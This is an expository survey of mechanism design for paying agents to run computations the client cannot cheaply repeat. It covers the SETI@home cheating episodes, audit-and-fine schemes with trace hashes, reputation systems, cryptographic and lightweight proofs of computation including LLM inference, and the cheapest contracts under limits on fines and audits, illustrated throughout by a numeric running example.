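# Mechanism design for delegated computation when computing is costly

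## The problem of paying for a computation the client cannot repeat

In delegated computation, a client gives a program and its input to an agent and pays for the output. *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation by Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), describes the client's problem as checking, with much less effort than running the program would take, that the output is what the program produces. This is sometimes easy, as when a client who asked for the factors of a large number multiplies them together. For many programs nobody knows such a shortcut, and the obvious check is to run the program again, which defeats the purpose of delegating it.

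Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants, addresses this problem through payment. Running the program costs the agent electricity and machine time, and an agent who gets the same money for a made-up answer saves that expense. The client therefore needs a payment rule that leaves an honest agent at least as well off as one who uses a lazy strategy, meaning any cheaper way of producing an answer, such as guessing, approximating or copying.

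Lazy strategies appeared early, even in a project that paid no money. SETI@home, launched in May 1999, sent pieces of radio-telescope data to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial transmissions. Volunteers earned only credit on public leaderboards, yet the team's own account, *SETI@home* (2025), lists hacking the software to get credit for unperformed jobs as one cause of wrong results. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes a patched version of the software that did no computation and returned bogus results. It also describes an "optimized" version whose outputs looked genuine, except that the official software could not reproduce them. A client who pays by results would find the optimized version harder to catch, because only re-running the computation exposes it.

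Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that fewer than 1 percent of SETI@home's work units showed signs of tampering, yet the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half of its resources had gone into finding the cheats. The team decided to send each job to two computers, accept the result if they agreed, and call in a third if they did not. This check uses at least half of the donated computing power. A project with millions of volunteers had enough computing power to do this, but a client who pays for each run would have to pay at least twice for every job.

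### The delegation game

Belenkiy and colleagues modeled such episodes as a game. The client announces a payment rule with a reward *r* for an answer it accepts and a fine *f* for an answer it catches as wrong. The agent then accepts or refuses the job. If it accepts, it picks an algorithm, either the prescribed one or any other, and returns an answer. The agent's utility, which it tries to maximize, is the expected payment minus the cost of the computing it does.

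An honest agent earns *r* minus the honest cost, the cost of running the prescribed program in full. Suppose instead that the agent uses an algorithm that gives the right answer with probability *q* and costs *cost(q)*, and that the client checks a wrong answer with probability *c*. The client then catches the agent with probability *p* = *c*(1 − *q*), and the agent's expected utility is

*u(q)* = *r*(1 − *p*) − *f p* − *cost(q)*.

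An audit is a check in which the client recomputes the task or has someone else recompute it. An agent with nothing to lose can refuse to pay a fine, so Belenkiy and colleagues have the client give jobs only to agents with enough credit to cover it. The fine cap is the largest penalty the client can collect, usually the amount of a deposit paid in advance.

A payment rule must satisfy two conditions. Incentive compatibility requires that honest execution pay the agent at least as well as any lazy strategy. The participation constraint requires that an honest agent earn at least what it could earn elsewhere, since otherwise it refuses the job. A rule can easily satisfy one condition and violate the other. Enormous fines deter guessing, but they may also deter honest agents who worry about a faulty audit. A generous flat wage attracts everybody, including agents who intend to guess.

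As a running example, suppose that an honest run costs the agent 10, running the program itself would cost the client 40, the agent can be fined at most 40, and a guess is never right. If the client offers a flat wage of 12 and never checks, an honest agent makes a profit of 2, and one that guesses makes 12. Raising the wage to 20 raises these profits to 10 and 20, so the agent still gains 10 by guessing. Auditing every answer removes the temptation, but the client then pays 40 for each audit plus a wage of at least 10, when it could have done the job itself for 40. To benefit from delegating, the client has to ensure honesty for less than 30, the difference between its own cost and the agent's.

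The assumption that a guess is never right seems unrealistic for some tasks. An agent asked whether a stretch of telescope data contains an alien signal will hardly ever be wrong if it always answers "no". Belenkiy and colleagues therefore require the agent to return, with its answer, a hash of the execution trace, which is the record of every intermediate state of the program's run. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, and any change to the data gives an unrelated one. An agent that skips the run can still guess "no" but has practically no chance of guessing the hash.

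The hash also commits the agent to one trace before anyone inspects it. This works because good hash functions are collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) shows that an adversary who computes for *t* steps finds such a pair with probability at most *t*²/2ⁿ, where *n* is a security parameter the designer chooses. With *n* = 256 and 2⁶⁰ steps, the probability is at most 1/2¹³⁶.

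When several agents take part, the best choice for one may depend on what the others do. A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, which illustrates both ideas, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with −5. Defecting is dominant, since 5 beats 3 and −3 beats −5, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Nash equilibrium is generally a weaker guarantee than dominance, and a game can have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the right and everyone driving on the left. A client whose payment rule makes honesty a Nash equilibrium must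 therefore also check whether laziness is one.

### What "no honest-cost assumption" can mean

A mechanism that "makes no assumption about honest cost" may do so in either of two senses, and they are nearly opposites.

A mechanism can ignore the cost of computing by leaving it out of the agent's utility. Kong and colleagues make this complaint about classical interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The theory treats the prover as an adversary of unlimited power, and an honest prover may have to do much extra work without being paid for it. The first rational proofs, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, reward the prover most on average for the true answer but also leave out the cost of finding it. In the running example, suppose a rule pays 12 on average for the right answer and 11 for a wrong one.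 If computing is free, the right answer earns 1 more. But if an honest run costs 10, the honest agent is left with 2, while an agent who guesses wrong still has 11.

In the other sense, the cost counts in full but the client does not know it. Belenkiy and colleagues do not assume that a client knows its agents' cost functions, because people value their machines differently and the cost varies with how busy a machine is. A client who offers 12 overpays an agent whose honest cost is 5, while an agent whose honest cost is 15 refuses the job or returns a guess. A mechanism that works without the client knowing the cost is stronger than one built on a known cost of 10, while one that leaves the cost out is weaker and may fail once someone has to pay for electricity.

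### Choosing a program and paying for it

Ordinary game theory treats a strategy as a rule that assigns actions to situations, and ignores the computation needed to apply the rule. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, replace the strategy with a program. Each player receives a private input, called a type, and chooses a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that reads the input and produces the action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input. The number can represent running time, memory, program length or anything else the modeller wants to penalize.

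Player *i*'s utility *uᵢ*(*t*, *a*, *c*) then depends on everybody's types *t*, actions *a* and complexities *c*. Averaging over the types and the machines' coin tosses gives the expected utility *Uᵢ*. A choice of machines is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every other machine *M′ᵢ* that the player could have used,

*Uᵢ*(*Mᵢ*, *M₋ᵢ*) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*M′ᵢ*, *M₋ᵢ*),

where *M₋ᵢ* stands for the machines of the other players. On paper this is the textbook definition. The difference lies in the alternatives, which now include every cheaper program, so lazy strategies need no separate treatment. Halpern and Pass assume that players know what each machine costs and pay nothing for finding the best one. That credits the agent with a good deal of cleverness, and a client who is designing payments against cheats should probably err in that direction.

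Their opening example has a single player, who sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. If computing is free, the player should test the number and collect the $2, however long the number is. But if the number is drawn at random from the odd numbers between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, and any computation long enough to test it costs $2, testing nets $0. Answering "composite" without testing costs nothing to compute and is usually right, but roughly 3 percent of odd numbers of that size are prime, so the expected penalty is about $29. Giving up nets $1, so the player prefers it even though they could find the answer.

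Viewed as a delegation contract, the example shows that a large fine cannot make up for a small reward. The $1,000 penalty rules out guessing, but the agent can still take the safe dollar instead of doing the work. To get the agent to run the test, the client would have to pay more than $3 for a right answer, enough to cover the $2 of computing and leave the agent with more than the safe dollar.

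Suppose the number given to the player in the example is prime. The best machine for that number just prints "prime" and stops, which incurs no computing cost. In ordinary games, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that can occur. That isn't true here, because the computing cost depends on the program that produced the answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. An agent who has already seen the output can deliver it with almost no computation.

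Charging players for computation can leave a game with no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in the ordinary game the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with equal probability. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that plays a fixed move and 2 for using one that randomizes. Against an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability, every strategy earns 0 on average before the charge, so randomizing yields −2 and always playing rock yields −1. If the opponent favours scissors, rock does even better. Hence nobody randomizes in equilibrium. Two fixed moves cannot be an equilibrium either, because at least one player would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

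Giving players 10,000 free steps of computation does not restore the equilibrium. A program that may toss at most *T* fair coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it cannot produce a probability of exactly one third. Players can come extremely close, and Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under natural conditions, such as when randomizing is free. The problem is therefore limited, but it matters for delegation, where clients audit at random and agents may shirk at random. Anyone who proposes a mechanism has to show that its equilibrium still exists when computation is costly.

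The revelation principle also fails. This standard result says, roughly, that whatever a designer can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by having everyone report their private information truthfully. In an example from Halpern and Pass, two players receive long bit strings that are either identical or agree in at most *k* places. The players win if they correctly tell which is the case while sending fewer than *k* + 2 bits each. They can win by each sending their first *k* + 1 bits to a trusted mediator, who compares them. Reporting the whole string would exceed the limit, so the truthful-report version of the game has no equivalent equilibrium. A client who plans to ask agents about their costs therefore cannot rely on the principle without checking how much work it takes them to answer.

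### Why clients do not simply demand a proof

A cryptographic proof would make much of this unnecessary. The agent computes a certificate along with the output, the client checks it quickly, and a false output passes only with negligible probability, whatever the agent's motives. But Woodcock and colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing systems could handle only smaller runs, mainly because producing the proof took so much computation. Campanelli and Datta (2024), in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, put the typical overhead at three or more orders of magnitude on top of the run itself.

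At a thousandfold overhead, the job that costs 10 in the running example costs about 10,000 with a proof, while the client could do it alone for 40. A single client saves money only if the run and the proof together cost less than 40, so the proof must cost less than three times as much as the run. No measured overhead for ordinary programs or large neural networks is near that yet, though overheads have fallen considerably for both.

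For ordinary programs the usual tool is a zkVM, or "zero-knowledge virtual machine". Developers compile a program, written in Rust for example, to a simple standard instruction set. The zkVM emulates the compiled program, records its execution trace and proves that the trace follows the rules. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), which benchmarked 58 programs on two zkVMs, reports that proving still takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the program on an ordinary processor.

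Progress is easiest to see in proving Ethereum blocks, the field's usual test load. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, Succinct took 10.3 seconds on average to prove a block with 200 graphics cards in May 2025. Axiom, which develops the rival OpenVM, reports 2.4 seconds on 16 cards for its 2.1 Preview version. That is a drop from about 2,060 card-seconds per block to about 38, although the blocks differ and the cards may too.

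The overhead of proofs has fallen similarly for neural networks. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described proofs of language-model inference as thousands of times slower than plain inference. By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens of text in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics card. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference on Solberg's own serving software, depending on the length of the text, and about 90 times as long as inference on a faster standard setup. Solberg also reports factors of 17 to 21 for a model that uses only a few of its parts for each token, but these understate the overhead because the serving software runs that model slowly.

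The 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. The inference took 1.86 seconds on the same card, or about an eighth of a cent at the same rental price. Anyone can download this model's weights, so a suspicious client could rent a card and repeat the run for a fiftieth of the price of the proof.

Sable has drawbacks besides proving time. The server must run an integer version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Each proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights and handles a model of 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second, but by default each proof checks a single token. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to leave the provider's serving software unchanged,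 but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of graphics-card time.

Proofs are the better choice today where many parties would otherwise repeat the same run. Validators, the computers that check Ethereum's blocks, each re-execute every block. Under the plan in the Ethereum Foundation's *realtime proving* (2025), they would verify one proof instead. Neuder's *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (2026) describes the same aim but warns that downloading much larger blocks could cancel the gain. In the running example, if a proof costs 50 times as much as the run, the two together cost 510. Thirteen clients who would each have spent 40 are then enough to make the proof worthwhile, if checking it costs them little. If the proof costs a thousand times as much as the run, it takes 251 clients.

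A proof can also be worth its price to a single client when the stakes exceed any fine the agent could be made to pay. Losing a deposit of 40 will not deter an agent who stands to gain 5,000 from a false answer, perhaps because someone has bribed it, and a client with that much at risk may be willing to pay 500 for certainty. A proof can also be worth buying for a client who cannot repeat the run at all because the provider keeps the model secret.

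Some protocols require less computation than a full proof but give the client less certainty, though still more than trust alone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, takes 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof of one inference of the model Llama-2-7B. In the lightweight alternative, the agent commits to the trace in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the entries along a sampled path through the network, which the client checks in about 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss a wrong answer, so the protocol deters a profit-seeking agent only if the client checks often enough or collects a large enough fine when it finds an error.

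## Random re-checking with rewards and fines

A client can keep an agent honest by re-running a random share of its jobs and fining it for each wrong answer. The larger the fine, the fewer jobs the client has to re-run, and Belenkiy and colleagues worked out the relationship between the two when a client hires one agent per job. In their scheme, the client re-runs each job with the same probability *c*, because it cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one without re-running the program.

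### A fine that works even if cheating is free

An agent whose method gives the right answer with probability *q* has, as before, the expected utility

*u(q)* = *r*(1 − *p*) − *f p* − *cost(q)*, where *p* = *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the client wants answers that are right with probability at least *ε*. It catches an agent that only just meets this standard with probability *p*₀ = *c*(1 − *ε*). The first theorem of Belenkiy and colleagues is that a rational agent will meet the standard or refuse the job if

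*f*/*r* ≥ (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀.

To prove this, take any method that falls short of the standard. It errs more often, so the client catches it with some probability *p* greater than *p*₀. Since (1 − *p*)/*p* decreases as *p* grows, *f*/*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, so *f p* is greater than *r*(1 − *p*). The agent therefore expects to pay more in fines than it collects in rewards, even before subtracting the cost of computing. That cost cannot be negative, so *u(q)* is negative, and the agent would do better to refuse the job.

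This argument barely depends on the cost function. The client doesn't need to know how much an approximation or a guess would save the agent, because the fine makes every such method a loss even if it is free. The client does need to offer more than the honest cost, but if it offers too little, the agent refuses the job instead of returning a false answer. For example, an agent whose honest cost is 15 would accept a flat wage of 12 and guess, but under this rule it turns the offer down.

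If a guess is never right, *p* equals *c*. A client who audits one job in ten then needs a fine-to-reward ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one who audits one in a hundred needs a ratio of 99. In the running example, auditing one job in ten with a reward of 10 requires a fine of 90, but the client can collect only 40, so it has to audit more often. Rearranging the condition gives *p* ≥ *r*/(*r* + *f*), which is one job in five for a reward of 10 and a fine of 40. An agent that guesses then earns 10 four times out of five and pays 40 the fifth time, for an average of zero. The audits cost the client an average of 8 per job. With the reward, it spends 18, compared with 40 for running the program itself.

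A client that doesn't know the agent's cost has to audit more. With a reward of 12, a fine of 40 and an honest cost of 10, a client that knows the cost only has to keep a guesser's earnings below the honest profit of 2, so auditing 19 percent of jobs is enough. A client that doesn't know the cost has to bring the guesser's earnings down to zero, which takes 23 percent. If the client raises the reward to 20 in case the cost is higher, the audit rates become 17 percent with knowledge of the cost and 33 percent without it. The theorem doesn't determine which combination of reward, fine and audit rate is cheapest. Pham, Khouzani and Cid study that question in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*.

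### Predictable answers and the trace hash

Enforcing high accuracy this way requires very large fines. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 stretches of telescope data contain no alien signal, so that an agent who always answers "no" is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses every signal the project is looking for. A client who audits one job in ten catches this agent on one job in 10,000, and would need a fine of 9,999 times the reward to deter it. Even a client who audits every answer needs a fine of 999 times the reward.

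Requiring the agent to return a hash of the execution trace with its answer solves this problem. Belenkiy and colleagues credit the idea to David Molnar, who had suggested it for SETI@home. They treat the program as a sequence of small operations and call its trace the inner state. If the program makes random choices, the client supplies the random seed so that both runs make the same choices. An audit compares the hashes as well as the answers, so if an agent always says "no", the client can fine it for returning the wrong hash.

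The agent can still toss a coin and do the work only on heads. The Unique Inner State Assumption is that no cheaper method does better than this. Formally, if inputs come from a given probability distribution, an algorithm whose expected cost is *γ* times the honest cost produces the right trace with probability at most

*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*neg*,

where *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and *neg* is a negligible number. So an agent who spends half the honest cost gets the trace right at most half the time, give or take a tiny amount of luck. Belenkiy and colleagues prove that essentially the same bound holds for the hash, if the hash function behaves like a random one. An agent can then get the right hash only by feeding the right trace into the function or by hitting on the right string by chance, and with the 160-bit hash they suggest, chance is no help.

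Their third theorem follows from this: a rational agent runs the prescribed program if the reward exceeds the honest cost, *f*/*r* is at least 1/*c*, and *c* is greater than *neg*/(1 − *neg*), which is practically zero. A client who audits one job in ten now needs a fine 10 times the reward. A fine 9 times the reward was almost enough, and the increase covers the chance that the agent guesses the hash.

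With a reward of 12 and a fine of 40, the theorem gives an audit rate of 30 percent of jobs. An honest agent nets 2 per job. An agent that guesses loses 3.6 per job on average, and one that computes half its jobs and guesses the rest loses 0.8. Each job an agent computes instead of guessing adds 5.6 to its expected earnings, so it does best by computing them all.

### Can an agent get the trace cheaply?

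Taken literally, the assumption is easy to break, because an agent that has already run the program on some input can store the hash and return it again without redoing the computation. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, note that someone may always have the answer to a single input stored, which is why the assumption concerns inputs drawn from a distribution. They add that an agent might save part of its work on one input and use it to process another with much less computation. A client who orders the same simulation many times with slightly different settings would give the agent many chances to do this.

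Neither trick harms the client much. If the hash is right, so is the output, and the client has only overpaid for it. The agent sees the input before it decides what to do, so when it has nothing useful stored, it faces the same choice as any other agent, and running the program is still its best option.

The dangerous methods are cheap and often right, but sometimes wrong. Suppose one step accounts for 8 of the honest cost of 10 and produces a single bit, and the trace records only the result. An agent that guesses the bit saves 8. With a reward of 12, a fine of 40 and audits on 30 percent of jobs, a wrong guess costs it 0.3 × (12 + 40) = 15.6 on average. It guesses wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 7.8, which is less than the 8 it saves. Guessing is far more profitable if the bit is as predictable as "no signal". The hash therefore protects the client only if the trace exposes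 the work inside every expensive step. Belenkiy and colleagues assume that the steps are small enough for this, and whoever prepares the program must make sure they are.

An agent that finds a faster algorithm will be fined if audited, even though its output is right, because its trace differs from the prescribed one. Belenkiy and colleagues count this as an advantage because it stops agents from substituting their own programs. But a client may also keep paying 12 for a job that someone has learned to do for 3. An agent whose faster hardware reproduces the same trace avoids the fine and keeps the savings.

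### Checking a few steps instead of the whole run

Checking single steps of a trace takes less computation than re-running the whole job. Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin built a system that does this in *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (1999). The agent saves the program's state at several points and commits to each state by sending its hash. The checking software then picks a point at random, requests the saved state from the agent, runs the program from there to the next point and compares the result with the next hash. If *L* of the *N* saved states are wrong, *K* such checks find an error with probability at least about 1 − ((*N* − *L*)/*N*)ᴷ.

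They illustrate the gain with an agent that has 100 jobs of 100 steps each and does only 95 percent of the work. If the agent skips five whole jobs, a client who re-runs one job has a 5 percent chance of catching it. For the same effort, the client could check one step in every job. The agent's best response is then to skip five steps in each job, and the client has a 99.4 percent chance of catching it.

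Monrose and colleagues left payment out of their design, but their random checks have a large effect on incentives. An agent that skips a tenth of the steps in a job saves a tenth of the cost of doing the whole job, and a single random check catches it one time in ten. If an agent that is caught loses its reward for the job, any reward above the cost of the whole job is enough to keep it honest, without a fine. This works only if the steps cost about the same and the agent cannot guess their results. Monrose and colleagues excluded steps that produce a single bit, which are easy to guess, and noted that steps of unequal length would need different weights in the random selection.

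Their test job, a search for a secret key, took 277 seconds on one machine without saving states, 458 seconds when the system saved the state ten times, and 1,452 seconds when it saved every step. Checking a tenth of the states took another 109 seconds, or 39 percent of the time the job took without saving. Much of this overhead came from the Java debugging tools of the time, so the figures are a poor guide to a modern system. Still, any agent that hashes a trace has some overhead of this kind, including the agents of Belenkiy and colleagues. The slowdown from ten saves, a factor of 1.65, would raise the honest cost in the running example from 10 to 16.5.

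Related schemes soon followed. Golle and Mironov's *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001) dealt with paid participants who claim credit for work they have not done. Their method checks predefined intermediate steps and applies only to inverting functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Golle and Stubblebine's *Distributed Computing with Payout* combined the rules for assigning, checking and paying for jobs in one scheme.

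### Agents who want to cause harm

Saboteurs are willing to lose money, so making wrong answers unprofitable does not deter them. In the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, however, an agent gets work only while its balance covers the fine, so even a saboteur has to stay solvent. If it gives wrong answers on a fraction *y* of its jobs, its balance changes on average by *r* − *y p*(*r* + *f*) per job, where *p* is now the probability that the client catches a wrong answer. To keep this from falling below zero it needs

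*y* ≤ *r*/(*p*(*r* + *f*)).

The smallest fine that deters guessing makes *p*(*r* + *f*) equal to *r*. The limit is then *y* ≤ 1, so an agent can get every job wrong and break even. To lower the limit, the client has to set a larger fine or audit more often. With a fine of 50 times the reward and audits on one job in ten, a saboteur can get at most about 20 percent of its jobs wrong. If 5 percent of agents are saboteurs, the client then accepts wrong answers on about 0.9 percent of all jobs. With a reward of 10 and a fine cap of 40, the client would have to audit 40 percent of jobs to keep saboteurs from getting more than half their jobs wrong.

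This limit applies only to averages, so a saboteur can build up a balance with honest work and spend it on the few jobs that matter most. The limit also disappears if agents can pay fines with money from elsewhere. In the last example, each wrong answer would cost a saboteur 10 on average, and one with a large enough budget could give as many wrong answers as it liked. Because the audit rate is fixed, it could not add to the client's workload, as it could if the client gave each job to several agents and re-ran it whenever they disagreed.

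### Unpredictable audits and collectable fines

The calculations so far assume that agents cannot tell which jobs the client will audit. If the client audits every tenth job, an agent can do that one honestly and guess the other nine. At a reward of 12, it makes a profit of 110 on ten jobs, while an honest agent makes 20. A poor random number generator can also make the audits predictable. Monrose and colleagues acknowledged that Java's generators at the time left their system open to such attacks, and suggested hardware generators instead. The client should also choose which jobs to audit only after the agent has committed to its answers, so that the agent cannot find out beforehand.

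Fines are also hard to collect, because an agent who owes one can leave. Campanelli and Gennaro object that the scheme has no way to make cheats pay, and consider it best suited to volunteer projects that reward people with points. Belenkiy and colleagues do propose that agents deposit the fine before they start, but this keeps out agents who lack the money. If the reward is 10 and the fine is nine times the reward, an agent working on 100 jobs at once must deposit 9,000 to earn 1,000 before costs.

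The client can withhold wages instead of requiring a deposit. In a variant that Campanelli and Gennaro describe, the agent hands in a batch of answers, and the client re-runs one at random and pays for the whole batch or for none of it. Suppose a batch of five jobs pays 50. An agent that skips one job saves 10 but has a one in five chance of losing the 50, so on average it gains nothing. Any batch price above 50 makes honesty the best choice if the Unique Inner State Assumption holds. The client spends about 18 per job, as it did with a fine of 40. The risk now falls on the agent, which must trust the client to pay and may lose five jobs' wages over one innocent mistake.

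These schemes save the client effort only on average, over many jobs. Kong and colleagues point out that the client must be able to run the whole program itself from time to time. A client with a single job and an audit rate of one in five has a 20 percent chance of spending 50, more than the 40 it would have spent without an agent. A client whose only computer is a phone may be unable to do the audit at all. It could pay someone else to do it, but then it would have to make sure this person does the work.

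### Reputation in place of fines

A client who deals with the same agents for a long time can punish them by withholding future work, as many volunteer projects do. BOINC, the software platform behind SETI@home and similar projects, has an optional policy called adaptive replication, which sends each job to more than one computer unless the first has a very good record. A computer caught cheating loses its good record at once (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018, *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*).

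Christoforou and colleagues combine reputation with audits. Their client sends each task to a fixed group of agents over many rounds and uses the agents' reputations to decide which answer to trust. Some agents are always honest, some are always wrong, and the rest learn from experience, becoming more likely to repeat behavior that paid more than they had hoped. The client pays rewards and may also impose penalties. Christoforou and colleagues compare four reputation formulas, two of them adapted from BOINC. They prove that with one of their own, in which reputation changes exponentially, the client eventually receives only correct results, though this does not guarantee that the first results are correct.

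The threat of losing future work is only as strong as the profit the agent expects from that work. An agent that makes a profit of 2 per job would have to miss out on 20 future jobs to lose as much as from a fine of 40. If the reward only covers the cost of doing the computation honestly, a good reputation is worth nothing to the agent, so a client who relies on reputation must pay more than that cost for every job. The threat also fails against an agent that is about to leave or one that can sign up again under a new name.

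## The cheapest contract when audits and fines are limited

Many combinations of reward, fine and audit rate can keep an agent honest, but some cost the client far more than others. Pham and colleagues worked out the cheapest combination for a client that can collect only limited fines and audit only a limited share of its jobs. They assume that agents are lazy but not malicious, that audits never err, and that both sides care only about their average earnings.

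### The client's problem

The client sets a reward *r*, a fine *f* and an audit rate *λ*, the probability that it audits a given answer. Each audit costs it *γ*. It pays *r* for every answer except those that fail an audit, for which the agent gets nothing and pays *f*. An honest agent never pays a fine, so a contract that keeps the agent honest costs the client *r* + *γλ* per job on average. The client minimizes this sum subject to

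*r* ≥ *H* and *λ*(*r* + *f*) ≥ *K*,

and to three caps: *r* ≤ *R*, *f* ≤ *F* and *λ* ≤ *Λ*.

The participation constraint is *r* ≥ *H*, where *H* is the honest cost plus any profit the agent could make elsewhere. In the running example, an agent with no better use for its machine has *H* = 10.

The condition *λ*(*r* + *f*) ≥ *K* is the incentive compatibility constraint. Consider a lazy strategy that saves the agent *s* and gives the right answer with probability *q*. The client catches the agent with probability *λ*(1 − *q*), and the agent then loses *r* + *f*. The agent does at least as well by being honest if *s* ≤ *λ*(1 − *q*)(*r* + *f*). Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* gives the condition, with *K* = *s*/(1 − *q*). *K* is the amount the agent saves, on average, for each wrong answer it returns.

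If a guess is never right, *K* is the honest cost of 10. The agent in the previous section saves 8 by guessing a single bit and is wrong half the time, so its *K* is 8/0.5 = 16. A trace hash brings *K* back down to 10 if the trace exposes the work in every expensive step. At a reward of 10, the condition then matches the cost-free bound of Belenkiy and colleagues, and at higher rewards it allows fewer audits.

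The client can credibly promise to pay at most *R* for one job and threaten a fine of at most *F*. The cap on its audit rate, *Λ*, depends on its computing capacity. A client whose machine has time to re-run one job in ten should pick those jobs at random, so that its audits stay unpredictable, and let them wait in a queue. The queue has limited storage, so the usable audit rate is slightly below the machine's full capacity.

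### Why the fine goes to its cap

A larger fine costs the client nothing, since an honest agent never pays it, and it lets the client audit less. The cheapest contract therefore always sets *f* = *F*.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, made the same argument about criminal law. If offenders respond only to the average punishment, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and have as many offenses as before, while spending less on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then a chance of conviction close to zero and an enormous fine. Becker also gave reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, and offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. For delegated computation, the main obstacle is collecting the money. An agent that has deposited 40 and owns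 nothing else loses 40 whether the fine is 40 or 4,000.

Faulty audits weaken the argument mainly because they expose honest agents to large undeserved losses. Suppose an audit wrongly fails 1 percent of right answers. The client keeps *λ*(*r* + *f*) at about 10, so an honest agent loses about 0.1 per job on average, whether the fine is 40 or 390. The client has to raise the reward by 0.1 but gets the money back in fines. However, an agent may be unable to afford an undeserved loss of 400, or unwilling to risk it. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) deals with audits of this kind, which judge a provider from a stream of noisy quality signals. One of its contracts limits the probability that a provider who keeps to the advertised quality is denied payment, and the limit holds whenever the contract ends.

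### Trading the reward against the audit rate

With the fine at its cap, the client needs an audit rate of at least *K*/(*r* + *F*). Its cost per job is then

*r* + *γK*/(*r* + *F*).

Raising the reward costs money but saves on audits, because the agent has more to lose. A small increase saves more than it costs as long as *r* + *F* is below √(*γK*). In the running example, *γK* = 400, so the client should raise the reward only until the reward and fine add up to 20.

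With a fine cap of 40, the reward and the fine add up to more than 20 even at the lowest reward the agent accepts. So the cheapest contract is the one from the previous section, with a reward of 10, audits on 20 percent of jobs and a total cost of 18.

Without fines, a client offering a reward of 10 would have to audit every job, for a total cost of 50. Raising the reward to 20 halves the audit rate and lowers the total to its minimum of 40, which is what the client would have paid to run the program itself. In general, when the fine cap is below √(*γK*) − *H*, the best reward is √(*γK*) − *F*, the audit rate is √(*K*/*γ*), and the total is 2√(*γK*) − *F*.

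If a client's budget is too small for that reward, it pays as much as it can and audits more often. With no fines and a reward of at most 15, it has to audit two jobs in three, at a total cost of about 41.7.

The cost rises much more when the client cannot audit often enough. A client who can audit at most one job in ten and collects no fines needs a reward of 10/0.1 = 100 to keep the agent honest, which brings the total cost to 104. A fine of 40 lowers the required reward to 60, but if the client can pay at most 50, no contract of this form both attracts the agent and keeps it honest. In general, no such contract can keep the agent honest when *R* + *F* is less than *K*/*Λ*.

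The table gives the cheapest contract in the running example for several fine caps, assuming that the client has a large enough budget.

| Fine cap | Reward, any audit rate | Audit rate | Cost per job | Reward, at most 10% audits | Audit rate | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 100 | 10% | 104 |
| 5 | 15 | 50% | 35 | 95 | 10% | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 30 | 90 | 10% | 94 |
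| 40 | 10 | 20% | 18 | 60 | 10% | 64 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 14 | 10 | 10% | 14 |
| 390 | 10 | 2.5% | 11 | 10 | 2.5% | 11 |

Even a small deposit saves the client a lot. If the client can audit as often as it likes, the first 10 units of deposit save it 10 per job, while raising the fine cap from 90 to 390 saves only 3. If it can audit only one job in ten, each unit of deposit up to 90 saves it 1 by replacing a unit of reward.

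A client with a fixed budget may want to divide the savings from fewer audits differently. In *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (2021), a server that makes a larger deposit faces fewer audits and receives part of the savings as a higher wage, which gives it a reason to make the deposit. In the contracts of Pham and colleagues, a larger deposit never raises the reward, so an agent gains nothing by offering one unless the client requires it.

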